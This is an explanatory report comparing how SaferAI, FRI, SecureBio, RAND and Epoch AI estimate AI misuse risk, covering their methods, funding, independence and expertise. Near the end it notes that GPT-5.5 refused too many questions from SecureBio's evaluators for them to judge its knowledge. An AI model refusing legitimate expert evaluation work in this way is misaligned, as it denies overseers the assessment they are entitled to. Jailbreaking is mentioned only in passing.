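# Funding, expertise and independence of the nonprofits that estimate AI misuse risk

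## What these groups produce and what independence means

AI misuse risk is the risk that people use AI systems to do deliberate harm, such as breaking into computer networks or building a biological weapon. Developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), test their own models for this risk. A few outside nonprofits also estimate it or supply measurements for such estimates. The best known are RAND, SaferAI, SecureBio, Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Anyone who wants evidence beyond what developers report has to rely largely on groups like these, so it matters what kind of figure each one publishes and how independent it is of the companies it checks.

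### What a misuse risk model is

A misuse risk model is a structured estimate of how likely deliberate harm with AI is, how bad it would be, and how much AI changes both. The technique comes from engineering. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study split a reactor accident into smaller failures, gave each one a probability, and combined the probabilities into a single estimate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, names that study as a particular inspiration for work on AI.

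SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates risk by multiplying three terms: how often someone starts an attack, the probability that every step succeeds, and the harm if they all do. SaferAI first estimates these terms for attackers who make little or no use of AI, as a baseline, and then for attackers with an AI model of a given ability. Nobody can observe the second case directly, so SaferAI infers it from risk indicators, which are measurable quantities such as a model's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), and asks experts to link the score to the attack.

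An invented example shows how the parts combine. Suppose 100 criminal groups each try a certain attack twice a year, one attempt in twenty succeeds, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is 100 × 2 × 0.05 × $1 million, or $10 million a year. If an AI model draws in 20 more groups, lets each group make three attempts a year, and raises the success rate to 8%, the expected damage becomes 120 × 3 × 0.08 × $1 million, or $28.8 million a year. The total nearly triples, although no single input rises by more than 60%. Modest errors in the inputs multiply in the same way, so it makes sense to check the inputs before the total.

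The difference between the two cases is called uplift, meaning the increase in an attacker's chance of success, reach or speed from using AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack and distinguishes three types of uplift: efficacy uplift (a larger share of attacks succeeds), volume uplift (attackers launch more of them) and target uplift (attackers can go after larger and better defended victims). A claim that AI "doubles" the danger is hard to interpret without knowing which of these has doubled and from what baseline.

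Estimates for biological attacks usually give the annual probability of a given number of deaths. FRI's main study of the subject, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), covers human-caused epidemics that kill 100,000 people. The median specialist surveyed put the annual risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI models reached certain abilities. Reporting this increase as fivefold leaves a very different impression from reporting it as 1.2 percentage points.

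Estimating risk is different from measuring what a model can do. A model that can explain how to grow a virus is what Jackson and colleagues call a source of risk, but harm also requires a person who wants to cause it, the means to do so, and defences that fail. A large increase in capability can therefore lead to a much smaller increase in risk. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a randomised trial of whether access to AI improves people's laboratory skills. They thought that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. That ratio is only a judgment, but it is a reason not to treat a laboratory result as a risk estimate.

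Developers' own safety frameworks mostly set a level of capability that counts as dangerous and attach safeguards to it, without estimating the resulting harm. Murray and colleagues object that nobody can compare such a threshold with a tolerable level of harm, such as the US aviation regulator's requirement that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A numerical estimate of harm also makes errors easier to detect. If a risk model predicts ten times the damage and yearly losses do not change, its developers need to explain the discrepancy.

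California's SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI both call for risk assessments, and the Code also calls for "state of the art" modelling, but neither defines the method in much detail. The developer therefore picks the scenarios and the tests, decides what result would be alarming, and reports on a product that it wants to sell. Jackson and colleagues point to strong commercial and geopolitical incentives for developers to present the risks as low. Honest developers have these incentives too, and an outsider cannot easily tell from a report whether the developer was honest.

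An outside estimate can check the developer's own but can rarely replace it, because the developer has information that outsiders lack, such as how people use its models. Some participants in the workshop wanted developers to produce at least the baseline risk models, and external evaluators to be free to challenge or extend them using their own information.

### The five groups

**SaferAI** started in 2023 and works on risk management and technical standards for AI. It is small, and eight of its staff signed the cyber report. The nine risk models in that report express risk as expected economic damage per year, and their makers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. SaferAI also rates developers' risk management. It is recruiting people to model chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, according to a job advertisement on Effective Altruism New Zealand's *Research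 Scientist* page.

**FRI** announced itself in December 2022 with a core team of six, including the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier research on forecasting it continues. FRI asks panels to estimate a probability directly, under stated conditions, whereas SaferAI builds up a total from the steps of an attack. Its biological study used 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters. Some of its panels include superforecasters, who are generalists picked for their record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The result is a distribution of the panelists' opinions, so it is limited by what they know.

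**SecureBio** is a biosecurity nonprofit with two divisions, one that builds an early-warning system for outbreaks and one that tests AI models. The second measures whether a model can help with dangerous biology and whether its safeguards hold, sometimes before the developer releases the model. SecureBio's *AI and Biotechnology Risks* lists research on AI going back to 2023, including the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of practical laboratory knowledge. A SecureBio score is a risk indicator and doesn't estimate how many people would attempt an attack or how many would die.

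**RAND**, a policy research institute that dates from the 1940s, is far larger, with more than 380 clients and donors and revenue of $469.7 million in fiscal 2025, according to RAND's *How We're Funded*. Its AI work sits mostly in the Center on AI, Security, and Technology, which RAND formed in late 2025 by merging a technology policy centre with one on biological threats. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on specialist biology software and found that they could manage the first steps. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) drew lessons for the US government from an exercise about AI and a virus. A RAND report from August, which Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) summarises, proposed nine ways to prevent an attack.

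**Epoch AI** began in 2021 as a group of volunteers collecting data on AI models and became an organisation in 2022. It has 34 staff, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. Epoch tracks computing power, chips, data centres and investment, runs benchmarks (the best known is in mathematics) and forecasts economic effects. Risk modellers can use its data to estimate how fast capabilities are growing, or how many organisations could afford to train a model of a given size.

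Neither Epoch AI nor RAND appears to have published a full misuse risk model in 2026. The research described in Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* does not include one. RAND came closer in February with a scoring tool for AI-assisted biological design. According to ThinkTankWeekly's *Developing a Risk Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Biological Design* (2026), the tool rates how severe a change to a virus would be and how much skill it would require, including how far AI lowers that requirement for less skilled people. That covers uplift and part of severity. A full model would also estimate how many people are likely to try and how often they would succeed. Anyone who cites "RAND's estimate" of the probability of an AI-enabled attack should be able to name its source.

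### Four kinds of independence

All five groups are legally separate from the developers, but legal separation does not guarantee independence in funding, access, personnel or outlook. A group may be independent in one of these respects without being independent in the others.

A conflict of interest is any financial, professional or personal tie that could bias a judgment, whether or not it does. Financial ties are the easiest to trace, and the clearest example is payment from the company being studied. Epoch AI gets most of its income from grants and donations, but its *Funders* page also lists paid or collaborative work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of testing their models, discloses when they do, and refuses any payment that depends on the result. RAND gets most of its revenue from US federal agencies, which have their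 own interests, and well under 1% from the private sector.

A group that takes no money from developers can still depend on them for model access. This is permission to test a model, including unreleased versions or versions without safeguards, and a developer can withhold it next time. SecureBio needs that permission for its pre-release work, and its policy is to request versions without safety filters and to state publicly when it received too little access. SaferAI's cyber risk models depend on access much less because they use scores on published benchmarks as input. This gives SaferAI more independence but less detail, since a benchmark score reveals little about a safeguard that only the developer can switch off.

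Ties between people are harder to see from an organisation's accounts. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio is a co-author of the study by Williams and colleagues, which conditions its forecasts on abilities that include a top score on a virology test of the sort SecureBio builds. SaferAI's cyber report has a RAND co-author. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a separate model from the Centre for the Governance of AI, thanks FRI for helping to run a forecasting survey, and Donoughe, FRI's Ezra Karger and Yo Shavit, who was at OpenAI in 2025, for discussions. It is sensible to consult the few people who understand a subject, but similar figures from two of these groups are weaker evidence than similar figures from unconnected groups, because the two may have used the same test or consulted the same experts.

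An evaluator is independent in outlook when it does not share the assumptions of those it checks. If a developer and its evaluator both assume that the main danger is a novice with a chatbot, the evaluator may test that scenario carefully and never look at a skilled team using specialist software. Disclosure forms would not reveal this problem. Having the same donors makes shared assumptions more likely but does not prove them. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It supports Epoch AI and has recommended gifts to RAND. The SaferAI backers described by Manifund, a funding platform, come from the wider AI safety field. Epoch AI reports that its staff disagree about whether advancing AI will be good for the world, which is some protection against everyone there sharing the same view.

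### Pressure towards low figures and high ones

A common worry is that industry pushes estimates down. A developer gains from a low estimate because it can release its model sooner and with fewer restrictions. In the National Academies' *Example of Funder Influence on Health Research* (2023), a speaker describes a precedent from the chemical industry, where a disinformation campaign over ozone depletion delayed regulation for several years and let DuPont protect its market share. The parallel is loose, since that was a corporate campaign and these groups are nonprofits with their own reputations to lose. Still, a nonprofit that hopes for another contract or early access to the next model has a reason to choose the milder of two defensible wordings.

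Philanthropy can push estimates the other way, toward higher risk. A funder who gives because it fears catastrophe may expect a high figure, and a group whose budget exists because the danger seems grave would find it awkward to report a low one. This bias can arise without any request from the funder, if researchers who think the risk is small do not apply for the grants or do not get them.

Knowing who paid for a figure is not enough to tell whether it is too high or too low, let alone by how much. The two pressures do not correspond neatly to two kinds of payer. A developer might welcome an alarming figure that advertises how powerful its model is, or that supports rules its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. An evaluator who takes a developer's money might be harsh in order to look independent. Figures can also be too low without anyone intending it. Participants in the workshop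 reported by Jackson and colleagues thought many current methods give something like a lower bound, because they cover only some of the ways an attack could happen.

### Questions to ask of a figure

1. How did the group make it? What exactly is the harm, what is the baseline, and which inputs are measurements and which are someone's judgment?
2. Who made those judgments, and did they know both the method of attack and what current AI can do?
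3. Who paid for the study, and who pays for the group as a whole?
4. What did the developer supply, in money, model access or information, and could it alter the text before publication?
5. Have the authors or directors worked for the developer or the funder, or do they hold shares or board seats that matter here?
6. Do the choices of scenario and method lean the way a funder would like, and would another reasonable choice have changed the answer?
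7. How have the group's earlier figures held up, and has a developer ever changed course because of one?
8. Which rules protect the work from pressure, and is there a case in which a rule visibly made a difference?
9. What decision is the figure meant to support? A rough lower bound may be enough to decide which defence to build first, and quite inadequate for declaring a model safe to release.

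## How the figures are built and where judgment enters

SaferAI's step-by-step models and FRI's panel forecasts both depend on judgment, though at different points. A few choices account for much of the size of the result.

### SaferAI's nine cyber models

Murray and colleagues sorted cyberattacks by attacker, target and method, placing attackers on a five-level scale from RAND that runs from hobbyists to the most capable states. With four security experts, they cut the combinations down to nine scenarios, including an amateur who redirects a company's invoices, criminals who lock a firm's files for ransom, and a state agency that steals weapons designs. The selection rules shaped the results before any estimating began. The team kept only attacks where it expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so an average over the nine would probably overstate AI's effect on cybercrime as a whole.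 But the team also favoured attacks with a long history, and the nine scenarios include no entirely new kinds of attack.

Each scenario becomes a chain of steps drawn from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' actions under 14 aims. Experts estimate each step's chance of success, assuming the previous step worked, and these chances are multiplied to give the attack's chance of success. In the scenario of ransomware against small firms, nine steps can fail, so overestimating each step's chance by 10% makes the final figure about 2.4 times too high (1.1⁹). The chain also ignores partial success, such as an intruder who copies some files but fails to lock them.

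The cyber report prints one baseline (the case without AI) in full, for that ransomware scenario.

| Input | Most likely value | Low to high |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | a separate range for each step |
| Ransom per successful attack | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

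With the loss rounded to $0.8 million, the product is $102 million a year. Nobody has counted most of the inputs. The figure of ten groups, for example, starts from an assumption by Murray and colleagues that 700 crews and individuals rent ransomware from its makers. They take 200 of these to be groups of the right size, 40% of those to pursue small firms, 40% of those to both steal and lock data, and 29% of those to break in as the scenario describes. Sources disagreed on the share that both steal and lock data, and the team used 40% because it was the easiest number to apply. Its upper estimate uses 70%.

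The team arrived at the ransom figure in a similar way. A survey put the average payment by firms of this size at $106,000. The team suspected this was the median, or middle value, but calculating expected harm requires the mean, which a few very large payments pull up. In the previous year's survey, the mean ransom demand was about five times the median, so they multiplied $106,000 by five, and then by 30%, the share of victims they think pay.

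Murray and colleagues checked their result against outside data. If every ransomware criminal earned what the model implies, ransoms would total about $600 million a year, while the analytics firm Chainalysis counted $813 million for 2024. This is reassuring about earnings per criminal, but it does not test the number of groups, which does not affect the comparison, or recovery costs, which make up four-fifths of the harm.

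### From a benchmark score to an increase in harm

SaferAI next estimates how these inputs change when attackers have AI. Its risk indicators are two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The team looked at more than 20 benchmarks and rejected most of them, many because they used multiple-choice questions or had an AI model do the marking. It then assigned one of the two chosen benchmarks to each input that AI might change.

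Some of the benchmarks are only loosely related to the quantities they stand in for. Cybench stands in for the size of ransom payments because it includes cryptography, although Murray and colleagues write that the payments probably have little to do with either benchmark. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, yet the largest proportional rise in harm from the AI of late 2025 was in the amateur's invoice fraud, which depends on deception.

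Turning a score into a level of ability requires a further rule. The team ranked 47 BountyBench tasks from easiest to hardest, with an AI model's help. A coding agent running OpenAI's o3 had solved five of them, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. Those ranks add up to 113 and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the team treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and none of the others. Going by the hardest task solved would have placed the same agent at 41. The published leaderboard had no results for newer models, and Murray and colleagues think this led them to understate the abilities of current AI even at the time. Their label "state of the art" refers to October 2025.

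For the ransomware scenario, experts estimated how an AI's ability would affect an attack through a Delphi study, in which participants give estimates, see one another's answers and may revise their own. SaferAI approached 43 security specialists, and nine agreed to take part. It asked them how likely a particular attacker was to complete a particular step against a particular target, given an AI that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. Each expert made 50 estimates, one for each of ten inputs at five levels of difficulty. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. Superforecasters then led an online discussion, after which the experts answered again. SaferAI's online summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, reports that this single scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

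Because of the expense, humans estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented specialists, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. Claude is Anthropic's model, so an AI developer's product supplied most of the judgments about how much AI helps attackers. This is relevant to the independence of the estimates, though it does not make them wrong.

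SaferAI combines the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which uncertain quantities depend on which others. Arrows run from the benchmark results to every input that AI might change. Software then picks one expert at random, draws a value for each input from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values to get a total. It repeats this many times (100,000 for the ransomware figures in the cyber report). This technique, known as Monte Carlo sampling, produces a spread of possible totals instead of a single one. The spread reflects only the experts' uncertainty about the inputs, not uncertainty about the structure, such as whether these are the right steps.

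### What the cyber models found

Expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the AI of October 2025, and rose significantly further with a hypothetical AI that solves essentially all the benchmark tasks. No single input explained the increase across scenarios. In some, AI mainly increased the number of attackers, while in others it mainly made attacks succeed more often or do more damage.

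Estimated harm fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts argued that the AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. But part of the apparent fall is an arithmetic effect of the method and is little evidence about AI. Where the baseline range was wide and lopsided, the simulated experts often gave a narrower and more even one, which lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same.

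For ransomware against small firms, the simulated panel's most likely total with the AI of late 2025 was $103 million a year. Ninety percent of the sampled totals lay between $9 million and $1.7 billion, a roughly 200-fold range. At the higher level of ability, the most likely total was $196 million, with a range from $30 million to $2.9 billion.

Because the totals are so spread out, the choice of summary number matters a great deal. The most likely total of $103 million is almost the same as the baseline of $102 million, which would suggest that AI had changed nothing, though the comparison is rough because the baseline is a simple multiplication and the other figure comes from sampling. The cyber report measures the increase by comparing means, which the few very large totals push up. SaferAI's online summary charts medians for the same scenario. In the human panel's results, the mean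 is higher than at least three quarters of the sampled totals. A mean is the right number for expected losses over many years, while a median is closer to a typical year. Anyone who quotes a multiple should say whether it compares means or medians.

The two panels can be compared directly on this one scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities for the steps were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When two quantities that are each 70% too low are multiplied together, the result is 9% of what it would have been. In the full model, the increase in harm based on the human panel's estimates was in places more than ten times that based on the simulated panel's. Murray and colleagues accept that their totals may therefore be systematically too low, which affects the eight scenarios that no human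 panel estimated.

Applying a standard correction would be rash because the direction of the error may depend on the question. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate simulated panels, cites an earlier study in which AI models rated scenarios higher than people did.

The human panel is not a reliable benchmark either. One expert gave a value for attacks with AI that was a third of the baseline value, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty. With only nine people on the panel, a few odd answers like these have a considerable effect on the results. Experts whose estimates are far from the group's ought to give wider ranges, but the correlation between distance from the group and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38.

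Some of the experts' disagreements were about things no benchmark measures. Several thought the barriers to entering the ransomware business are money and reputation, so better AI would add few attackers. Others expected newcomers to bypass the established gangs. The experts also disagreed about whether an AI that is good at coding would help in negotiating a ransom.

### Parts or whole

A commenter on SaferAI's online summary argued that showing security experts the AI model and asking them to estimate the total damage would be more accurate than using a formula to combine their estimates of the parts. The commenter reasoned that if experts agree about the parts but disagree about the total, they disagree about how to combine the parts, and the organiser's formula hides this. SaferAI's formula also treats its inputs as independent and defences as fixed, but profitable attacks attract more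 attackers, and heavy losses lead firms to spend more on protection. An expert estimating the total could allow for both effects.

SaferAI replied that its experts found narrow questions easier, and that with a broad question each expert may have a different scenario in mind. It pointed to studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which estimates built from parts did better, but granted that those findings may not carry over to AI. It also wants to know where the risk comes from, which a single total cannot show. It largely conceded the point about feedback between attackers and defenders. It would like to run both kinds of estimate and use the broad one to correct the narrow one, but has not yet had the time or the money.

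The commenter seems to have the better case on accuracy, at least for cybercrime, where attackers and defenders react to each other within months. But SaferAI's figures can be checked in a way that a panelist's hunch can't, because an outsider who thinks that 40% should be 70% can change the number and see how it affects the result.

### FRI's study of biological risk

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, FRI asked its panel directly for the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how the answer would change under 13 conditions, each supposing that tests in the first quarter of 2026 had shown that AI had a particular ability.

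The median expert's estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5%, for example, if AI matched the best of several expert teams on the Virology Capabilities Test. The median was 1.25% if AI had enabled half of all non-experts to produce live influenza virus. The study then added two safeguards to that scenario. AI companies would protect their models against jailbreaking (tricks that get a model past its restrictions), and the law would require firms that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The median fell to 0.4%, which removes about nine-tenths of the increase. A developer could not fairly credit its own safeguards with the whole reduction, because the result combines both measures and no AI developer can carry out the screening.

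The event FRI uses is broader than an "AI-enabled attack" because it does not require that anyone used AI, and narrower because it has a death threshold. An epidemic with 90,000 deaths does not count, while one with 110,000 counts the same as one with 50 million. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reached a similar-looking result for a different event, an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. It estimated that the annual probability would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Converting FRI's percentages into expected deaths would require a similar assumption about deaths per epidemic.

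SaferAI's baseline is a world without useful AI. FRI's 0.3% is an unconditional forecast for 2028, so it already includes whatever AI progress each panelist expected. For example, a forecaster might put the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI has the ability, and think there is a 10% chance that it will. The overall figure is a weighted average, so the forecaster's risk without the ability must be about 0.17% (0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.17% ≈ 0.3%). The risk with the ability is therefore nine times the risk without it, though only five times the overall figure. A consistent forecaster who gives 0.3% and 1.5% cannot think the ability more than 20% likely, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%.

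A conditional forecast also differs from an estimate of cause and effect. A forecaster who learned that AI had passed a hard virology test by early 2026 would infer that AI was advancing quickly in general, perhaps in ways that matter more than the test. Some of the rise to 1.5% may reflect that inference, so removing this one ability from a model would not necessarily bring the risk back to 0.3%.

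The change in a median can also differ from the change the typical expert expects. If three experts' forecasts go from 0.1% to 0.1%, from 0.3% to 1.5%, and from 2% to 3%, the median rises fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%. Yet only one of the three expects a fivefold rise, and the typical expert expects the risk to grow by half. The ranges plotted around the medians in FRI's summary show how precisely the study estimated the middle of expert opinion, not how far apart the experts were.

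The choice of whom to ask can matter more than any of this. Specialists and generalist forecasters gave similar answers in FRI's 2025 study, but not in a tournament FRI ran in 2022. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the median biological-risk expert in the tournament put the chance of human extinction from an engineered pathogen at 1%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.01%. The gap was much smaller for a lesser catastrophe, at 3% against 0.8%. Views seem to diverge most on the rarest events, where forecasters have the least experience to draw on.

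Agreement within a panel is weaker evidence than it looks. When the Forecasting Research Institute later showed forecasters the results of a laboratory trial along with one another's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk moved much closer together, and most forecasters lowered their figure for 2028 slightly. The trial results gave them good reason to converge, but seeing the other forecasts may also have drawn them towards the middle. Nobody can separate the two effects because the forecasters saw both.

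### The choices side by side

| Choice | SaferAI's cyber models | FRI's biological study |
|---|---|---|
| Which hazard | Nine attack types, chosen partly because AI seemed likely to help | Any human-caused epidemic above a threshold |
| What counts as harm | Economic loss in dollars, with no separate count of deaths or distress | More than 100,000 deaths, with no grading above that |
| Which baseline | Attackers without useful AI | The panel's overall forecast for 2028 |
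| What stands for AI's help | Scores on Cybench and BountyBench | 13 stated abilities, including a virology test score |
| Whose answers count | Nine experts for one scenario, simulated experts for eight | 46 specialists, with 22 generalists reported separately |
| Which summary number | Mean in the cyber report, median in the online summary | Median |
| Safeguards | Attackers get past all of them | Tested as separate conditions |
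| What the reader can see | One baseline in full, with a promise to release all nine models | Six of the 13 abilities charted in the summary |

SaferAI assumes that safeguards fail and that defences do not improve, which raises its figures, but the cautious simulated experts and the outdated BountyBench results lower them. Nobody has measured the net effect. Murray and colleagues think the models can still help compare risks and set priorities.

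The last row of the table matters because a reader can only rework the parts of an estimate that the group has published. For the ransomware baseline, those parts are nearly every input and the reason for it. For a panel forecast, they are the wording of the question and a summary of the answers, because the panelists did the reasoning behind each number in their heads.

### A worked example with invented numbers

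Two hypothetical analysts estimate the yearly harm from one kind of AI-assisted attack. All the numbers in this example are invented. Both analysts multiply the attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, and each could defend every input to a critical audience.

| Input | Analyst A | Analyst B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 (reported cases only) | 2,000 (with an allowance for unreported cases) | 2 |
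| Chance of success | 4% (last year's rate) | 8% (five-year average) | 2 |
| Harm per success | $500,000 (direct costs) | $1.25 million (with lost business) | 2.5 |
| Expected harm per year | $20 million | $200 million | 10 |

The totals differ by a factor of ten even though no input differs by more than a factor of 2.5. Inputs vary more in the real models. In SaferAI's ransomware baseline, the highest plausible number of criminal groups is 40 times the lowest.

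Suppose both analysts think the harm would be half as large without AI. Analyst A reports a rise from $10 million to $20 million, and analyst B reports a rise from $100 million to $200 million. They agree that AI doubles the harm because their disagreements change the estimates with and without AI by the same factor, which cancels out of the ratio. But their estimates of the harm AI adds, $10 million and $100 million, still differ tenfold, and the added harm is the figure to compare with the cost of a safeguard or the benefits of releasing a model.

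Some choices do not cancel, such as how effective to assume safeguards are. If analyst B decides that safeguards prevent three-quarters of attackers from getting AI's help, a quarter of the attacks do harm at the AI-assisted rate and the rest at the original rate. The total is 0.25 × $200 million + 0.75 × $100 million, or $125 million. AI now adds 25% to the harm instead of 100%, although the model's abilities have not changed. In its cyber models, SaferAI in effect assumes that safeguards stop no one, on the grounds that even the leading developers' AI models can still be jailbroken. The resulting multiples therefore apply to AI without working safeguards, and a developer with evidence that its safeguards work could reasonably argue for a lower figure.

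## Who does the estimating and what they know

Unmeasured numbers in these estimates come from people's judgment, so it matters whether those people were in a position to know. Estimating misuse risk requires four kinds of knowledge, and hardly anyone has all of them.

| Knowledge of | Inputs that depend on it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard, such as virology or network intrusion | The chance that each step of an attack succeeds | Fields of study and years of practical work |
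| AI systems | How much a model with a given test score would help | Regular use of current models, or good past forecasts of AI progress |
| Attackers | How many people would try, how often and against whom | Careers in intelligence, policing or incident response, and access to unpublished data |
| Probabilistic risk assessment | How the inputs combine and how wide the ranges should be | Earlier work in nuclear safety, aviation or insurance |

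Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought useful estimates require people who know both the hazard and AI. They also thought such people were rarer than hazard specialists, who are already scarce. Jackson and colleagues expect the shortage to ease as practical knowledge of AI spreads.

### FRI's panel

FRI's panel is strongest on the biological hazard. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, FRI recruited 46 specialists from leading molecular biology laboratories, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Of these, 78% held a doctorate. Twenty-seven (59%) reported expertise in both biosecurity and wet-lab research (hands-on experiments with cells, microbes and chemicals), 11 only in biosecurity, and eight only in wet-lab research. The most common fields of study were biology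 (46%) and medicine (26%).

These are good credentials for judging how hard it is to make a virus. But the probability of a human-caused epidemic also depends on how many people want to cause one, and a molecular biologist has no special insight into that. FRI's summary gives no count of panelists who had studied terrorist groups or worked on AI.

The panel's knowledge of AI looks weaker. Most participants thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on SecureBio's virology test until after 2030, yet OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. This mistake affects the overall forecast of 0.3% more than the conditional forecasts, which assume AI has this ability. If the panelists expected too little progress in AI, the overall forecast is probably too low.

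The 22 generalists on the panel had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. That record suggests they can turn mixed evidence into sensible probabilities, but it is little guide to how well they forecast very rare events. If the true risk of an epidemic is 0.3% a year, the chance of ten years without one is 97%. If the risk is 3% a year, the chance is still 74%, so a decade of results would barely separate a good forecaster from a bad one. The workshop participants thought that generalists could match specialists on some questions, but were less sure about highly technical ones, such as how much an AI ability helps with one step of a cyberattack.

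### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) with the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit. The test covers the sort of problem that a young researcher would take to a senior colleague. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the question writers were virologists with at least one year of graduate research and an average of almost six. SecureBio found many of them at the American Society for Virology's annual meeting.

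Sixty-eight virologists contributed more than 500 questions based on their laboratory experience. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other specialists reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) gives the number of virologists as 57, perhaps because the two figures cover different groups of contributors.

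To get a human score, SecureBio asked virologists to name their specialities and gave each one questions from those areas. According to AI Frontiers, none of them had helped to write or review the questions they received. They averaged 22.1%, while o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. Because these scores come from different sets of questions, it is fairer to compare o3 with each virologist on that virologist's own set, where o3 beat 94% of them.

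Specialists scored only 22.1% in their own field. Each correct answer is a consensus among a few virologists, and SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse at identifying that consensus than it had expected. AI models are good at it, presumably because they have learned from the writings of the whole field. But the models consistently disagreed with the answer key on a few questions, and SecureBio began to consider how to measure progress once expert opinion is no longer a reliable standard.

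The virologists can write an excellent virology test, but they would be guessing at how much AI helps an attacker. When SecureBio asked some of them whether they used AI models in their work, all said no, although almost all expected that a model as good as they were would make them much more productive.

Scores have risen since then. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and did better than every virologist who had taken the test. Only one earlier model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had done that. Comparison with human experts can't rank models that all outscore every expert. It can also rest on very few answers. On another SecureBio test, which covers very rare biological knowledge, the only person who outscored GPT-5.5 had answered two questions.

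SecureBio also has its own scientists question a model at length. Three staff members with doctorates and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours questioning GPT-5.5. Its reasoning impressed them, but it refused too many of their questions for them to assess its knowledge of the virology in which two of them specialise.

Mueller and Donoughe (2026) write in *2025 in Review* that SecureBio's AI team tripled in size during 2025 and combines virology, machine learning, software engineering and policy. They regard how test scores translate into real-world risk as an open question. Answering it would take knowledge of attackers and of risk assessment, neither of which they list among the team's skills.

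### SaferAI's staff and outside experts

SaferAI's staff have more experience in managing risk than in the hazards they model. According to Manifund, Malcolm Murray, who leads the modelling, has worked in risk management for over ten years and was a managing vice-president at the research firm Gartner. The head of policy, Chloé Touzet, has an Oxford doctorate and spent five years as a researcher at the OECD. James Gealy, the head of standards, was an engineer in aviation, and the managing director, Henry Papadatos, has a master's degree in robotics and data science.

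Adam Gleave, who awarded SaferAI a grant through Manifund, wrote that many of the team were junior, including the executive director, Siméon Campos, and that the more experienced members came mostly from parallel fields, such as aviation standards, risk management outside AI, and labour policy. He thought the team collectively had the necessary skills but would need a lot of coordination to combine them. Gleave still gave SaferAI most of his remaining budget and called it a reputable and informed source. His criticism is credible partly because he has little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of a group he funds.

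Manifund's profile of SaferAI lists nobody with a background in cybersecurity, and much of the cybersecurity knowledge in the cyber report came from outside SaferAI. Eleven of the report's 20 authors came from other organisations, including Cisco, the AI security firm Irregular, RAND and the Alan Turing Institute. One specialist reviewed each baseline model, and Murray and colleagues usually accepted that person's changes. They acknowledge that a reviewer who starts from a finished set of numbers may stay too close to those numbers.

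The nine specialists who estimated AI's effect on ransomware were a convenience sample, meaning SaferAI used the people it could get. If those who took part were more worried about AI than those who declined, the estimates would be too high, but nobody has compared the two groups.

### RAND and Epoch AI

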